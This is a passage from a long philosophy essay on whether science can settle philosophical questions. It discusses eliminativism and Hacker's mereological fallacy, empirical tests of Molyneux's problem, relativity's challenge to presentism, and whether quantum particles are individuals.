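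Memory is a better example of what usually happens. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could not remember new events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He got better at it from day to day, though each time he thought he was doing it for the first time. Psychologists concluded that "memory" covers several abilities that depend on different parts of the brain. They kept the everyday notion but corrected it, so memory belongs near the gene on Patricia Churchland's scale.

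In one future that Paul Churchland imagined in 1981, neuroscientists describe brain states as shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, and a spoken sentence is only a one-dimensional projection of such a shape. Some neuroscience now looks somewhat like this. In 2012 Mark Churchland, Paul and Patricia's son, and his colleagues reported that when a monkey reaches for something, the activity of its motor cortex follows a rotating path through an abstract space of firing rates. But that finding is about movement, and neuroscientists who study higher abilities still talk about decisions, expectations and confidence. In 2021 Mohsen Jamali and colleagues found neurons in the human prefrontal cortex whose activity depended on whether a character in a story had a true or a false belief. This shows that our brains keep track of what we take other people to believe, though an eliminativist could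 say that they do so in the terms of a false theory.

None of these findings comes close to showing that beliefs do not exist. They support correcting everyday notions of the mind one at a time, and neuroscientists have mostly used those notions to decide what to look for.

### Wittgenstein's alternative

Wittgenstein would have thought the Churchlands' question about whether beliefs exist came from confusion. He thought philosophical problems arise when we misunderstand our own language, and that we get rid of them by looking carefully at how we use words. In section 109 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he wrote that "we may not advance any kind of theory" and that description must replace explanation.

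Wittgenstein's rejection of philosophical theories may itself sound like a theory about philosophy, which would make it self-contradictory. Spiegel (2021), in *Naturalism, Quietism, and the Threat to Philosophy*, avoids the problem by reading Wittgenstein as rejecting only philosophical theories that imitate scientific ones.

Hacker's *Passing by the Naturalistic Turn*, an attack on Quine, is the most combative statement of this view. Hacker argues that even if Quine destroyed the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, philosophy would not become part of science. Quine assumed that philosophers produce statements of their own, and that only analyticity could distinguish these from scientific ones. Hacker replies that philosophers produce no such statements, but clarify what other people say and form "a tribunal before which scientific theory may be arraigned" when the theory stops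 making sense.

Hacker doesn't want philosophers to supply foundations for science, and he thinks Descartes's attempt to find them was confused from the start. But philosophers who judge scientists by standards the scientists did not set are still doing a kind of first philosophy, because they correct science from outside.

Hacker argues that beliefs are not brain states. We can say "he believes that it's raining, but it isn't", but saying "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" is a kind of contradiction. If my belief were a state of my brain, I could refer to that state and add that it isn't raining, without any oddity. Hacker and the Churchlands agree that neuroscientists will not find beliefs in the brain. The Churchlands take this as a reason to doubt that beliefs exist, while Hacker takes it to show that beliefs belong to people rather than to brains.

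His argument proves less than he thinks. Someone who says "I believe that it's raining" is usually telling us about the weather, which is why it sounds wrong to add that it isn't raining. A scientist who reported the state of her own brain would not be telling us about the weather, even if that state were her belief that it's raining. The oddity may therefore come from how we use the sentence rather than from what a belief is.

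### A monkey, its neurons and a drink

Hacker's best-known criticism of neuroscience is in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett. They accused leading neuroscientists of saying that brains decide, believe and see, when it makes sense to say this only of whole people or animals. They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, add that it is not strictly a fallacy, because someone who says that the brain decides has misapplied a word rather than argued badly.

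Some descriptions of a whole also apply to its parts, as when a man's leg hurts. Others do not, and Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, give the example of an aeroplane, which flies although its engines do not. They ask what behaviour would show that a word like "believe" or "decide" applies. A child who sees a cat run under a sofa may toddle over and look for it, so we can say that she thinks it is there. Her brain can't toddle or look, so in their view it would be nonsense, and not merely false, to say that her brain thinks the cat is under the sofa.

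A real example makes the test easier to assess. Smortchkova, in *Pieces of Mind*, cites a 2009 paper by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen whose title describes neurons in part of the brain as representing confidence in a decision. Kiani and Shadlen trained two monkeys to watch moving dots and look towards one of two targets to show which way most of the dots were going. A correct answer earned a drink. On some trials, a third target offered a smaller but certain drink. The monkeys took the certain drink more often when the motion was hard to see. When they turned it down, they were right more often than on trials without that option. Some neurons fired at a high rate before a choice in one direction and at a low rate before a choice in the other. When the monkey took the certain drink, these neurons tended to fire at rates in between.

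Decisions and confidence pass the test if they belong to the monkey, which shows its confidence by gambling on the larger drink. The title allows that reading, on which the neurons represent the monkey's confidence. But in the ordinary sense of the word, a map represents a town because people share conventions for reading it. Nobody inside the monkey reads its neurons, so in that sense they represent nothing. Bennett and Hacker would presumably prefer to say that the firing rates vary with how willing the monkey is to gamble.

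The rewritten sentence reports the same result, which supports Bennett and Hacker's claim that they are not attacking anyone's experiments. It also suggests that the original wording did little harm. Denis Noble, a physiologist who wrote the foreword to their book, proposed a further test for new uses of words, which is to state the opposite and ask whether any experiment could decide between the two. "These neurons represent confidence" passes this test, because Kiani and Shadlen would have had to withdraw the claim if the neurons had fired in the same way whether or not the monkey took the certain drink.

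Bennett and Hacker have a stronger case about people whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the side that only his left hemisphere could see and a snowy scene on the side that only his right hemisphere could see, then asked him to pick related pictures. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Neuroscientists often say that the left hemisphere didn't know what the right had seen and made up a story. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut explains why abilities that normally work together no longer do, and that calling one half of the brain ignorant adds nothing. They are right that this way of talking can make us think we understand more than we do, since it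 doesn't explain how the patient came up with his story.

### Does usage fix what makes sense?

Daniel Dennett and John Searle answered Bennett and Hacker at a 2005 session of the American Philosophical Association, which Sage describes in *Neuroscience and Philosophy*. Dennett agreed that brains do not literally believe or decide, but he thought that parts of a brain can "sort of" believe things, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she understands what doctors do. On this view, scientists can explain a clever ability as the work of simpler parts. Bennett and Hacker reply that sort-of beliefs can only sort of explain anything, and joke that a brain is equally a sort of ocean, since both are grey, wrinkled and full of currents.

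The joke misses Dennett's point, because nobody has learned anything about brains by treating them as oceans. Bennett and Hacker accept that analogies can be fruitful, citing physicists who developed a successful theory of electricity by comparing it to a flowing liquid. They deny that Dennett's analogy has produced anything similar. That is a claim about the results of research, and philosophers cannot establish it by examining the ordinary meaning of "believe".

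Searle went further than Dennett and held that consciousness is literally a property of the brain. Bennett and Hacker object that neuroscientists could discover only that certain brain states accompany consciousness in an animal, and that ordinary speakers say people wake up, not that their brains do. They conclude that Searle must be proposing a new way of talking, which they think adds nothing. They also argue that if he were a brain inside a body, he would weigh about three pounds.

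A 2019 experiment makes this reply less convincing. Researchers at Yale pumped a blood substitute through pig brains four hours after slaughter and restored some activity in the cells. They added drugs that suppress signals between neurons and watched for the electrical activity that goes with consciousness, with an anaesthetic ready in case it appeared. They saw none. The worry that the brains might wake up seems intelligible, but on Bennett and Hacker's view it made no sense, because a brain on its own can't behave in any way that would show it was conscious. It would have been reckless to ignore the worry because English speakers don't call brains conscious.

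Figdor (2017) makes the boldest reply. She thinks we should take biologists literally when they write that neurons prefer or that fruit flies decide, unless we have a reason not to. According to *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that "predict" refers to the same kind of action in a child, a dog and a neuron, but leaves open whether neurons predict anything. In *2. The Evidence*, Figdor bases such extensions of psychological terms on qualitative and quantitative analogies.

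Dopamine neurons illustrate the quantitative kind. In monkeys, they at first fire when juice arrives. Once a monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice then fails to come, their firing drops when it was due. The equation that describes this pattern is closely related to one psychologists had already used to describe how whole animals learn to expect rewards.

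Hacker could object that the equation for a pendulum also describes some electrical circuits, in which nothing swings. But physicists say that the current in such a circuit "oscillates", a word that comes from the Latin for swinging, and nobody finds this confusing. A shared equation can give scientists a good reason to say that both a neuron and a child "predict", even though it does not prove that they do so in the same way.

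Bennett and Hacker say that scientists are free to introduce new concepts. Their complaint is about neuroscientists who use old words and intend the old sense. This assumes that there is a single old sense to check against. Cowley (2011), in *Concepts not just yardsticks but also heuristics*, denies that we can assume competent speakers agree about a concept as disputed as consciousness. A philosopher who relies on common usage would therefore need to find out what it is, and experimental philosophers have shown how often assumptions about usage need checking.

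Hacker's deeper claim is that even if usage changes, we can always distinguish a rule for using words from a statement that follows the rule. He compares this to the difference between specifying a measure and using it to measure something. That difference is real, but measurements can give us a reason to change the measure. In 1983 the authorities on measurement redefined the metre as the distance light travels in a certain fraction of a second, because physicists could by then measure the speed of light very precisely.

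Scientists have often corrected their own concepts too. Bennett and Hacker mention two theories they consider conceptually confused. One gave a negative weight to phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape when things burn. The other held that light travels through a medium called the ether. They credit Einstein with exposing a confusion about relative motion in the ether theory, which he did while developing a better one. Philosophers can also expose conceptual confusions, as Bennett and Hacker did for split brains, but this gives them no more authority over usage than scientists have. The metre has an official definition, but nobody has defined what it takes for a neuron to predict something. A neuroscientist who says that a neuron predicts something should be able to say what would count against that claim.

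## Two old questions that experiments reached: newly gained sight and the present moment

Hacker thinks no experiment can settle a philosophical question, while the Churchlands expect neuroscientists to settle many. Two older disputes suggest that it depends on the question. In one, philosophers predicted what a blind person would recognise on gaining sight. Psychologists were eventually able to test the prediction, and their observations have nearly answered the question. The other dispute is about whether only the present exists. Physicists found that relativity has no place for the single worldwide present that people had taken for granted. This did not prove either side right, but philosophers can no longer ask the question in its old form.

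### The cube and the sphere

In 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician whose wife had gone blind soon after their wedding, sent John Locke a problem. A man born blind can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight and saw the two on a table, could he tell which was which by looking? Locke did not reply. Molyneux sent the problem again in 1693, and Locke printed it the following year in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*.

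Locke agreed with Molyneux that the man would fail, at least "at first sight". The man knows how the corner of a cube presses into his hand, but he has not yet learned how something that feels that way looks. In 1709 George Berkeley went further and argued that the ideas we get from sight and touch have nothing in common. We connect them only because we have often had them together, much as we connect a word with its meaning.

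Leibniz thought the man could succeed if he had time to think and knew that the two objects were the cube and the sphere. The man would already know from touch that a cube has eight corners, while a sphere is the same all over. Leibniz added that a blind man and a paralysed man who had learned only by sight would arrive at the same geometry, although they shared no images.

The first evidence came in 1728, when the surgeon William Cheselden described a boy whose cataracts he had removed. At first, the boy thought everything he saw was touching his eyes. Berkeley took this as confirmation of his view, but Diderot and others objected that the boy's eyes had needed time to recover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux’s Problem*, surgeons reported more cases in the nineteenth century, but the patients differed too much for useful comparison.

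### Five patients in India

Richard Held and colleagues published a much better controlled test in 2011. They worked with Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India, and tested five patients aged 8 to 17. Four were born with dense cataracts, and the fifth had opaque corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes.

The researchers used 20 pairs of shapes from a children's building set, large enough for the patients to see despite their blurred vision. In each trial the patient examined one shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. All five took the tests within two days of the operation on their first eye.

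| First examined by | Picked out by | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Touch | 98% |
| Sight | Sight | 92% |
| Touch | Sight | 58% |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. The first two scores show that the patients understood the task and could tell the shapes apart by touch alone and by sight alone. Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question was probably no.

Held and colleagues also retested three of the patients, one after five days, one after a week and one after nearly five months. None had received any training, but their scores for matching touch to sight had risen to about 80%. The shapes in the second test were new, so the patients had not simply memorised how particular objects looked. The researchers suggested that the patients had learned to connect features that people can both see and feel, such as corners and edges. They also thought the necessary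 connections in the brain might already have been in place, because the patients had learned so quickly.

### What the patients could see

Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objected that the patients might have failed because they could not yet see three-dimensional shapes. They could match one seen shape with another just by comparing outlines or overall appearance, but to match a seen shape with a felt one, they had to see it as a solid object that would look different from another angle. In an earlier study, three people who had gained sight two weeks to three months before saw a shaded picture of a cube as several separate shapes. Schwenkler suggested testing whether patients could recognise the objects from different angles, and using rotating objects, simpler solids or flat figures.

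Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, points out that flat figures bring a new difficulty. Blind people can feel a flat figure only as a drawing with raised lines, and blind children often make mistakes even with raised circles and squares. Some of them may not think of a shape as something with an unbroken outline. Cheng still thinks the question can be tested, but only after much more preparation than Schwenkler had in mind.

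Later cases support Schwenkler's suspicion. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child*, filmed a Tibetan girl from the moment she could first see. Within 24 minutes she was reaching accurately for objects. On the second day she could recognise by sight an object she had just held and looked at together, but not one she had only seen. On the third day she could recognise by sight objects she had only seen or only felt. So a patient who fails such a test soon after surgery may lack the vision it requires, rather than a link between vision and touch.

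Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023, *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*) tested two boys in Ethiopia who had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each boy matched blocks he had felt to blocks he saw in nine trials out of ten, although neither could combine the images from his two eyes to see depth. These results fit the rapid improvement in India, but they are weak evidence about first sight because the boys had already been using their eyes for several days.

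Early blindness does seem to have some lasting effects. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* describes a test in which people who had recovered from congenital cataracts judged which of their hands was touched first. Most people find this harder with their hands crossed, because they automatically take account of where they see each hand. The former patients had this difficulty only when the experimenters mixed in sounds. They could connect touch with visual space, but they did not do so automatically.

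### Chicks that hatched in the dark

Animals avoid many of these problems. In 1795 Adam Smith argued that the behaviour of newly hatched chicks showed Berkeley was wrong. John Stuart Mill later objected that what is true of animal vision may not be true of ours. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, based an experiment on Smith's observation. Chicks hatch with working eyes, and a day in darkness does them no harm.

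The chicks hatched in the dark and spent at least 24 hours with two wooden cubes, either both smooth or both studded with metal bolts. The researchers then put each chick in a lighted arena with one cube of each kind behind a mesh. Young chicks approach things they are used to, so a chick that recognised its own kind of cube should have gone towards it. Of 103 chicks, 72 went near a cube. Those raised with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choice time near the smooth one, compared with 45% for those raised with studded cubes. The groups already differed in the first minute.

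This is good evidence that chicks can connect touch and sight without having experienced the two together. But the difference is an average over many birds, and the chicks were distinguishing smooth cubes from bumpy ones, not cubes from spheres. Human babies are a closer match for Molyneux's man. Some researchers have reported that babies a few hours old look longer at a shape they have felt in their mouths, but others have had trouble repeating those results.

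The best current answer to the question Locke printed, then, is that people cannot pass the test at first sight but can within days. It is still uncertain whether someone whose eyes and visual cortex worked well could pass at first sight, and surgery cannot yet restore both to good working order.

### What matching leaves open

Molyneux asked whether the man could tell which object was the cube, which means applying a concept he had learned by touch to something he could see. The experimenters tested whether patients could match shapes, but neither success nor failure shows whether seeing and feeling a cube involve the same concept. A patient may have the right concept but fail because of poor vision, or may succeed by working out the answer as Leibniz proposed. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* points out that a patient in Held's study could have noticed that a block had many edges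 and picked the object that looked busiest.

The answer also leaves open whether concepts of shape are innate. Schwenkler (2015), commenting on Altieri's *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, agrees with Altieri that someone who believes in innate concepts need not predict success. A person might be born with the concept of a cube and still fail the test, if sight and touch represented shapes differently and the brain did not translate between them. Berkeley's claim that the two kinds of idea have nothing in common can also be defended in a weaker form. The chicks make it unlikely that every animal has to learn the connection, but a follower of Berkeley could say that chicks inherit a link between two quite different ideas. Deciding whether the ideas are linked or are really the same requires an account of what makes two ideas the same, which a better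 matching score would not provide.

### Why there is no single "now"

Presentism is the view that only present things exist. For a presentist, dinosaurs did exist and our great-grandchildren may exist one day, but neither are part of reality. Eternalists hold that past and future things are as real as present ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presentism* (2018), the most common argument for presentism is that it is common sense. Another argument is that a headache that exists hurts, and last year's headache does not hurt, so it no longer exists.

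Before Einstein published his special theory of relativity in 1905, presentists did not have to explain which distant events were happening now. The theory rests on two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed in a straight line, and light travels through empty space at the same speed for all of them.

Suppose a woman on a bench sends a flash of light to a distant mirror at eleven o'clock and sees it return at one. Light took as long to go as to come back, so she concludes that it reached the mirror at noon. A man walking towards the mirror passes her bench at noon. For a flash of his own to reach the mirror together with hers, he would have had to send it before eleven, because he was further away then. He would get it back before one, because he is walking to meet it. By the same reasoning, he concludes that the light reached the mirror slightly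 before noon. So for him, what is happening at the mirror at noon is slightly later than the flash's arrival.

The size of the shift is

Δt = vL/c²

where v is his speed, L is the distance to the mirror and c is the speed of light. For a mirror across the street it is far too small to notice. But suppose he is walking at 1.4 metres per second towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. His speed is about 4.7 billionths of the speed of light, and light takes 2.5 million years to cover the distance. Multiplying the two gives 0.0117 years, or a little over four days. If the woman gets up and walks the other way at the same speed, the two will disagree by more than eight days about what is happening in Andromeda now.

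Roger Penrose made the example famous in 1989 by imagining that the inhabitants of Andromeda are deciding whether to invade the Earth. For one walker the fleet has already left, while for the other the Andromedans are still deciding. Neither walker can see these events, since the light will take 2.5 million years to arrive.

### From a stroll to a real future

C. W. Rietdijk in 1966 and Hilary Putnam in 1967 independently used this result to argue that the future is already real. *Time and Physical Geometry* (Putnam 1967) contains the better-known version, which runs roughly as follows:

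1. I am real now, and so is someone who is walking past me.
2. Everything that exists now is real, including distant events that are simultaneous with me by my own measurements.
3. There are no privileged observers. If being simultaneous with me makes something real, then so does being simultaneous with anyone else who is real.
4. Some events in my future are simultaneous with the person walking past me, by that person's measurements.
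5. So some events in my future are already real.

Wüthrich (2012), in *The fate of presentism in modern physics*, points out that for any two events in the space-time of special relativity, some third event is simultaneous with each of them for some observer. Given enough observers, the argument therefore implies that every event in the history of the universe is real. Putnam concluded that the problem of the future had been "solved by physics and not by philosophy", and that no philosophical problems about time remained.

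But only step 4 is physics. Physicists have excellent evidence for it because they have tested relativity in many other ways. Step 3 sounds like Einstein's first principle, but that principle is about the laws of physics, not about which events are real. Putnam introduced step 3 as an assumption about the concept "real", so someone could reject it without disputing any measurement.

One way to reject it is to say that the fleet's departure is real for one walker but not for the other. Wüthrich thinks this concedes too much, because presentists mean to say what exists, not merely what exists for someone.

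### Stein's reply

Howard Stein answered Rietdijk and Putnam in 1968. *On Relativity Theory and Openness of the Future* (Stein 1991) restated the reply and added a proof. Stein asked which events are already settled as of a particular place and moment. He required that each event be settled as of itself, and that if one event is settled as of a second, and the second as of a third, then the first be settled as of the third. He also required that anything that could have influenced an event be settled as of that event, and that something always remain unsettled.

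Only one relation defined by the geometry of space-time alone meets these conditions. Under this relation, an event is settled for me, here and now, if light or something slower could have reached me from it. If we added one event too far away for its light to have arrived, we would have to add all such events, because they are all geometrically equivalent. We could then move from one to another, as Putnam did, until the whole future was settled.

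Stein argues that Rietdijk and Putnam derived an absurdity by assuming a present that extends across space, which already had no place in relativity. Events can still become settled, but only relative to a particular place and time. The fleet's departure will not be settled for either walker for another 2.5 million years, whatever their walking speeds.

Putnam had considered this option and disliked it. He imagined Oscar, who lives and dies too far away for any signal to have reached us. One day it will be true for us that Oscar existed, although it was never true for us that he exists. This is odd, but not contradictory. Clifton and Hogarth (1995), in *The definability of objective becoming in Minkowski spacetime*, accept Stein's proof but think it too narrow, because it considers only what has happened from the standpoint of a single event. Stein also says no theorem can establish whether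 the relation he found deserves to be called "becoming". Stein's reply does not help presentists much, since they want a present that includes more than one place.

### Three ways to keep the present

Presentists, who hold that only the present is real, can say that one observer's measurements of simultaneity are the true ones, although no experiment can show whose. Arthur Prior, a logician and leading presentist, took the disagreement between observers as a sign that relativity is incomplete, according to *Time of Philosophers, Time of Physicists, Time of Mathematicians* (2011). This view agrees with every measurement, but it requires a fact about the universe that nobody could discover. That would be less of a problem if physicists needed a preferred frame for other reasons. One version of quantum mechanics uses one, and *Arrival-time distributions as a probe of the preferred foliation*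 (2026) proposes to look for it by timing the arrival of particles. If the experiment worked, the best argument against a preferred frame would no longer hold.

A second option is to redefine the present so that all observers agree about it. In one of the models Hinchliff examined in 2000, the present is a single point, so only what is here and now exists. In another, it consists of the events whose light is just arriving, so it includes Andromeda as it was 2.5 million years ago. Both definitions are consistent with relativity, but neither describes what people mean when they wonder what a friend abroad is doing now. *A Theory of the Big Bang in McTaggart's Time* (2025) instead gives each observer a separate present in a separate "fragment" of reality, and avoids contradiction because no fragment contains two presents. It is hard to see how this differs from saying that things are real only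 relative to an observer.

The third option relies on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In models where matter fills space evenly, the history of the universe divides naturally into successive moments, known as cosmic time. Cosmologists use cosmic time when they say the universe is 13.8 billion years old. A presentist can say that the present is the latest of these moments. Most of us would then be wrong about which distant events are happening now, because the Sun is moving at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the cosmic average. For events in Andromeda, our ordinary way of measuring simultaneity would be off by roughly two thousand years.

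Real matter is also lumpy, so cosmic time is an average. In 1949 Kurt Gödel found a solution to Einstein's equations that describes a rotating universe with no cosmic time. Viglione (2025) adds a new objection in *Not-so-Absolute Cosmic Simultaneity*. Whether two events really are simultaneous should not depend on other events that have no causal connection with them, but Viglione argues that in one attractive version of cosmic simultaneity it does.

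Wüthrich concluded that any presentism compatible with modern physics is "metaphysically repugnant". That is a judgment about what presentists would have to accept rather than a result in physics, and those who find eternalism even harder to believe may be willing to accept it.

### One question becomes two

Whether only the present exists was a single question in 1900, but philosophers now have to ask separately whether there is a present that extends across the universe and whether events really come to be. Rovelli, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, argues in *Neither Presentism nor Eternalism* (2019) that there is no such present, because the success of relativity counts against it. But he thinks events really do come to be. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), he calls the static "block" that many people inferred from Putnam's paper "unmotivated", since relativity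 describes how events follow one another and gives no reason to say that nothing happens.

Eternalists accept the same equations as Rovelli, so their disagreement with him is not about physics in the way that the dispute over a universal present partly is. Physicists have not settled it either. *Becoming, Duration, and the Evolving Block Universe* (2026) defends a universe that grows as time passes, and looks for a physical structure that could mark its leading edge. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) lists the status of temporal passage among the deepest open questions in the foundations of physics.

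Some presentists now argue from physics too. The Stanford Encyclopedia's February 2026 revision still reports that relativity is widely thought to be a serious problem for them, but it also describes a 2025 argument by David Builes and Michele Odisseas Impagnatiello. Under the fundamental laws of physics, what happens next seems to depend only on the present state of the world, not on how the world reached that state. We should expect this if only the present exists, because there is then no past to make a difference. An eternalist can answer that the past may exist and still affect the future only through the present, just as a distant city can exist and affect us only through what reaches us from it.

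## Whether quantum particles are individual things

Quantum mechanics has made philosophers rethink the idea that the world consists of separate things, much as relativity made them rethink the present. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that the world does not consist of separate things at the most basic level, and that most metaphysicians have failed to notice because they ignore physics. Their book is the strongest attack naturalists have made on armchair metaphysics.

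### Two particles in two boxes

If we toss two coins, there are four equally likely outcomes: both land heads, both land tails, only the first lands heads, or only the second lands heads. The chance of getting one head and one tail is therefore one half, even if nobody can tell the coins apart.

Nineteenth-century physicists counted gas atoms the same way, but quantum particles don't behave like coins. Suppose that we put two particles of the same kind in two boxes, where a "box" stands for any state a particle can be in, and that every possible arrangement is equally likely.

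| Particles | Possible arrangements | Number | Chance of one in each box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Both left; both right; A left and B right; B left and A right | 4 | 1/2 |
| Bosons, such as photons | Both left; both right; one in each | 3 | 1/3 |
| Fermions, such as electrons | One in each | 1 | 1 |

Two fermions never share a state, which is why the electrons in an atom fill one shell after another instead of all settling in the lowest. With two boxes, two bosons share one two thirds of the time, more often than classical particles would. These differences are hard to notice in ordinary gases, which have far more available states than particles. With a million boxes, two classical particles would share one about once in a million trials, two bosons about twice, and two fermions never.

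Ludwig Boltzmann, who developed the classical method of counting arrangements, assumed that gas atoms are individuals, so that swapping two of them produces a new arrangement. In *Metaphysical Underdetermination as a Motivational Device*, French describes how Max Born and Werner Heisenberg concluded that quantum particles are not individuals, because swapping two of them does not produce a new arrangement. The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote that "one cannot demand an alibi of an electron", meaning that we cannot establish which of two electrons is which.

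Mary Hesse compared quantum particles to money in a bank. If you have two pounds and two accounts, both pounds can be in the first account, both in the second, or one in each. That makes three arrangements, as with bosons, because there is no fact about which pound is in which account.

Leibniz held that no two things share all their properties. Even two perfectly matching coins differ in location. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000), the usual reading of the mathematics implies that two electrons in a joint state don't differ even in that way. They have the same mass and charge, and the same chance of turning up in any given place. If they are nevertheless two individuals, Leibniz's principle is false, and something beyond its properties must make each electron the one it is. Philosophers call this a haecceity,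 or "thisness". Naturalists tend to dislike haecceities, since no experiment could detect one. If electrons are not individuals, the principle doesn't apply to them.

### A rule for metaphysicians

Ladyman and Ross think that metaphysicians seldom learn from results like these because they wrongly picture the world as a container full of small objects that make things happen by banging into one another. In this picture, each object is itself a container, and we explain what it does by what its parts do. Ladyman and Ross call metaphysics of this kind "the philosophy of A-level chemistry", after the exams that British pupils take at eighteen. They add that we have no reason to expect natural selection to have given us reliable intuitions about anything much smaller or more distant than what our ancestors dealt with.

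In *Protecting rainforest realism*, a symposium on the book, Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues (2010) largely accept this criticism. Paul Humphreys quotes the metaphysician Peter van Inwagen, who wrote that he could not see how a chair could have any structure except a spatial one or an arrangement of parts, although chemists and physicists have found much more structure in chairs.

Ladyman and Ross propose a rule to keep metaphysicians in touch with science (quoted in its final form in Melnyk 2011, *Can Metaphysics Be Naturalized?*). Under this rule, we should take a new metaphysical claim seriously only if it would help to show how two or more scientific hypotheses, at least one of them from fundamental physics, explain more together than they do separately. By "fundamental" they mean the part of physics that measurements anywhere in the universe can test. A theory of causation might qualify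 if it showed how the causes that doctors look for fit with physical laws that don't mention causes, but not if it merely matched our intuitions.

### From things to structure

Ladyman and Ross's own metaphysics begins with a problem in the argument that quantum particles are not individuals. French points out that the odds have another explanation. In quantum mechanics, we can add "A left, B right" to "B left, A right" to get one new state, or subtract one from the other to get a different one. Together with "both left" and "both right", that makes four states, as many as there are outcomes for two coins. Bosons can be in "both left", "both right" or the sum, while fermions can only be in the difference. Neither kind ever turns into the other, so particles that start in one group of states stay in it. On this account, A and B can be individuals just as coins are, and the odds are different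 only because the particles can't enter some of the four states.

Both accounts fit all the observations, so we can't tell from the physics whether electrons are individuals. Ladyman responded by rejecting an assumption that both accounts share, that the world is basically made of objects. He and Ross defend ontic structural realism, the view that relations are more basic than things and that particles are at most the points where relations meet. Money in the bank is again a rough comparison. It is only a record of what the bank owes you, so there are no separate pounds to be individuals or non-individuals. But a debt still relates two things, a bank and a customer, whereas Ladyman and Ross want relations that do not depend on things at all.

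Cian Dorr, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that Ladyman and Ross have said clearly what this means. We normally describe a relation by saying that it holds between one object and another. Someone who thinks that relations are more basic should be able to describe them without mentioning objects, and Dorr finds no such description in the book. Its slogans fit several very different views. One is that a complete description of the world would not need to name any particular object, which people who believe in objects can accept. Another is that the world is a mathematical structure that is also physically real. Ladyman and Ross refuse to say what makes a structure physical rather than mathematical, which Humphreys calls "an intellectual evasion". In their reply to Stanford and colleagues, they say that they see no empirical reason to draw a sharp boundary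 between physical and mathematical structure, and accept that their account of structure is incomplete.

Philosophers have also responded to the tie in ways other than moving to structure. French defends structural realism, but he denies that the statistics alone force anyone to accept it. Bas van Fraassen took the same tie as a reason to give up metaphysics. Michael Redhead and Paul Teller tried to break it. They argued that if particles are individuals, it is a mystery why we never find them in mixed states, such as a plain "A left, B right". The mystery does not arise if particles are not individuals, because then there are no such states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply, which is that the universe may have begun without mixed states and the laws of quantum mechanics have kept it that way.

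Physicists are still exploring which kinds of particle statistics are possible. In 2025 Zhiyuan Wang and Kaden Hazzard showed that some theoretical models of materials contain particle-like disturbances that are neither bosons nor fermions. Their result makes it less safe to assume that bosons and fermions are the only possibilities. But no known elementary particle behaves like these disturbances, so we can't infer from the result whether electrons are individuals.

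### Telling two electrons apart

Simon Saunders found a way to treat electrons as individuals without haecceities. Physicists can prepare two electrons so that their spins always come out opposite when measured along the same axis. Neither electron has a definite spin beforehand, and each is equally likely to come out up or down, so neither has a property that the other lacks. But each has a spin opposite to the other's, and nothing can have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two of them. Saunders calls such objects weakly discernible, borrowing the idea from Quine. Two identical spheres a mile apart in an otherwise empty universe would also be weakly discernible, because nothing can be a mile from itself.

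If this is right, electrons obey a version of Leibniz's principle that counts relations of this kind. The most common objection is that the argument is circular, because a relation between two electrons presupposes that there are two. This objection is good if the relation is supposed to explain why there are two electrons, but weaker if Saunders only wants to show that physicists' own descriptions imply that there are two. But Leibniz wanted a difference between one thing and another, something true of only one of them, and "each is opposite to the other" is equally true of both electrons.

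Caulton (2013), in *Discerning “indistinguishable” quantum systems*, also raises a technical objection. Saunders and his allies, he argues, relied on quantities that change when the particles are swapped, which are not legitimate for particles of the same kind, and he offers replacements that do not change. Even if the repaired argument works, it need not threaten structural realism. Muller (2011), in *Withering away, weakly*, counts weak discernibility in favour of structural realism. If only relations distinguish the electrons, that is roughly what a structural realist would expect.

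More recently, some philosophers have questioned whether electrons share all their properties. Physicists can tell an electron in a laboratory from one in the Andromeda galaxy. The two seem to share all their properties because we assume that the labels A and B in the mathematics name particles. Adam Caulton identified this assumption in 2014, and quantum mechanics doesn't require it. If we drop it and pick out electrons by where they are or what they are doing, we can always find a difference between two fermions. Leibniz's principle then fails only for bosons in the same state.

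But this approach lets us divide the same pair of particles into individuals in infinitely many ways. Our two fermions had only one possible arrangement, with one in each box, but the same mathematical state also describes two particles that are each spread over both boxes, in different ways. These descriptions can't all be correct. Physicists can choose a convenient one, for instance when the particles are far apart, but no general principle selects the true one. This gives Ladyman and Ross some support, since it suggests that how the world divides into things depends partly on us.

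### Does the rule pass its own test?

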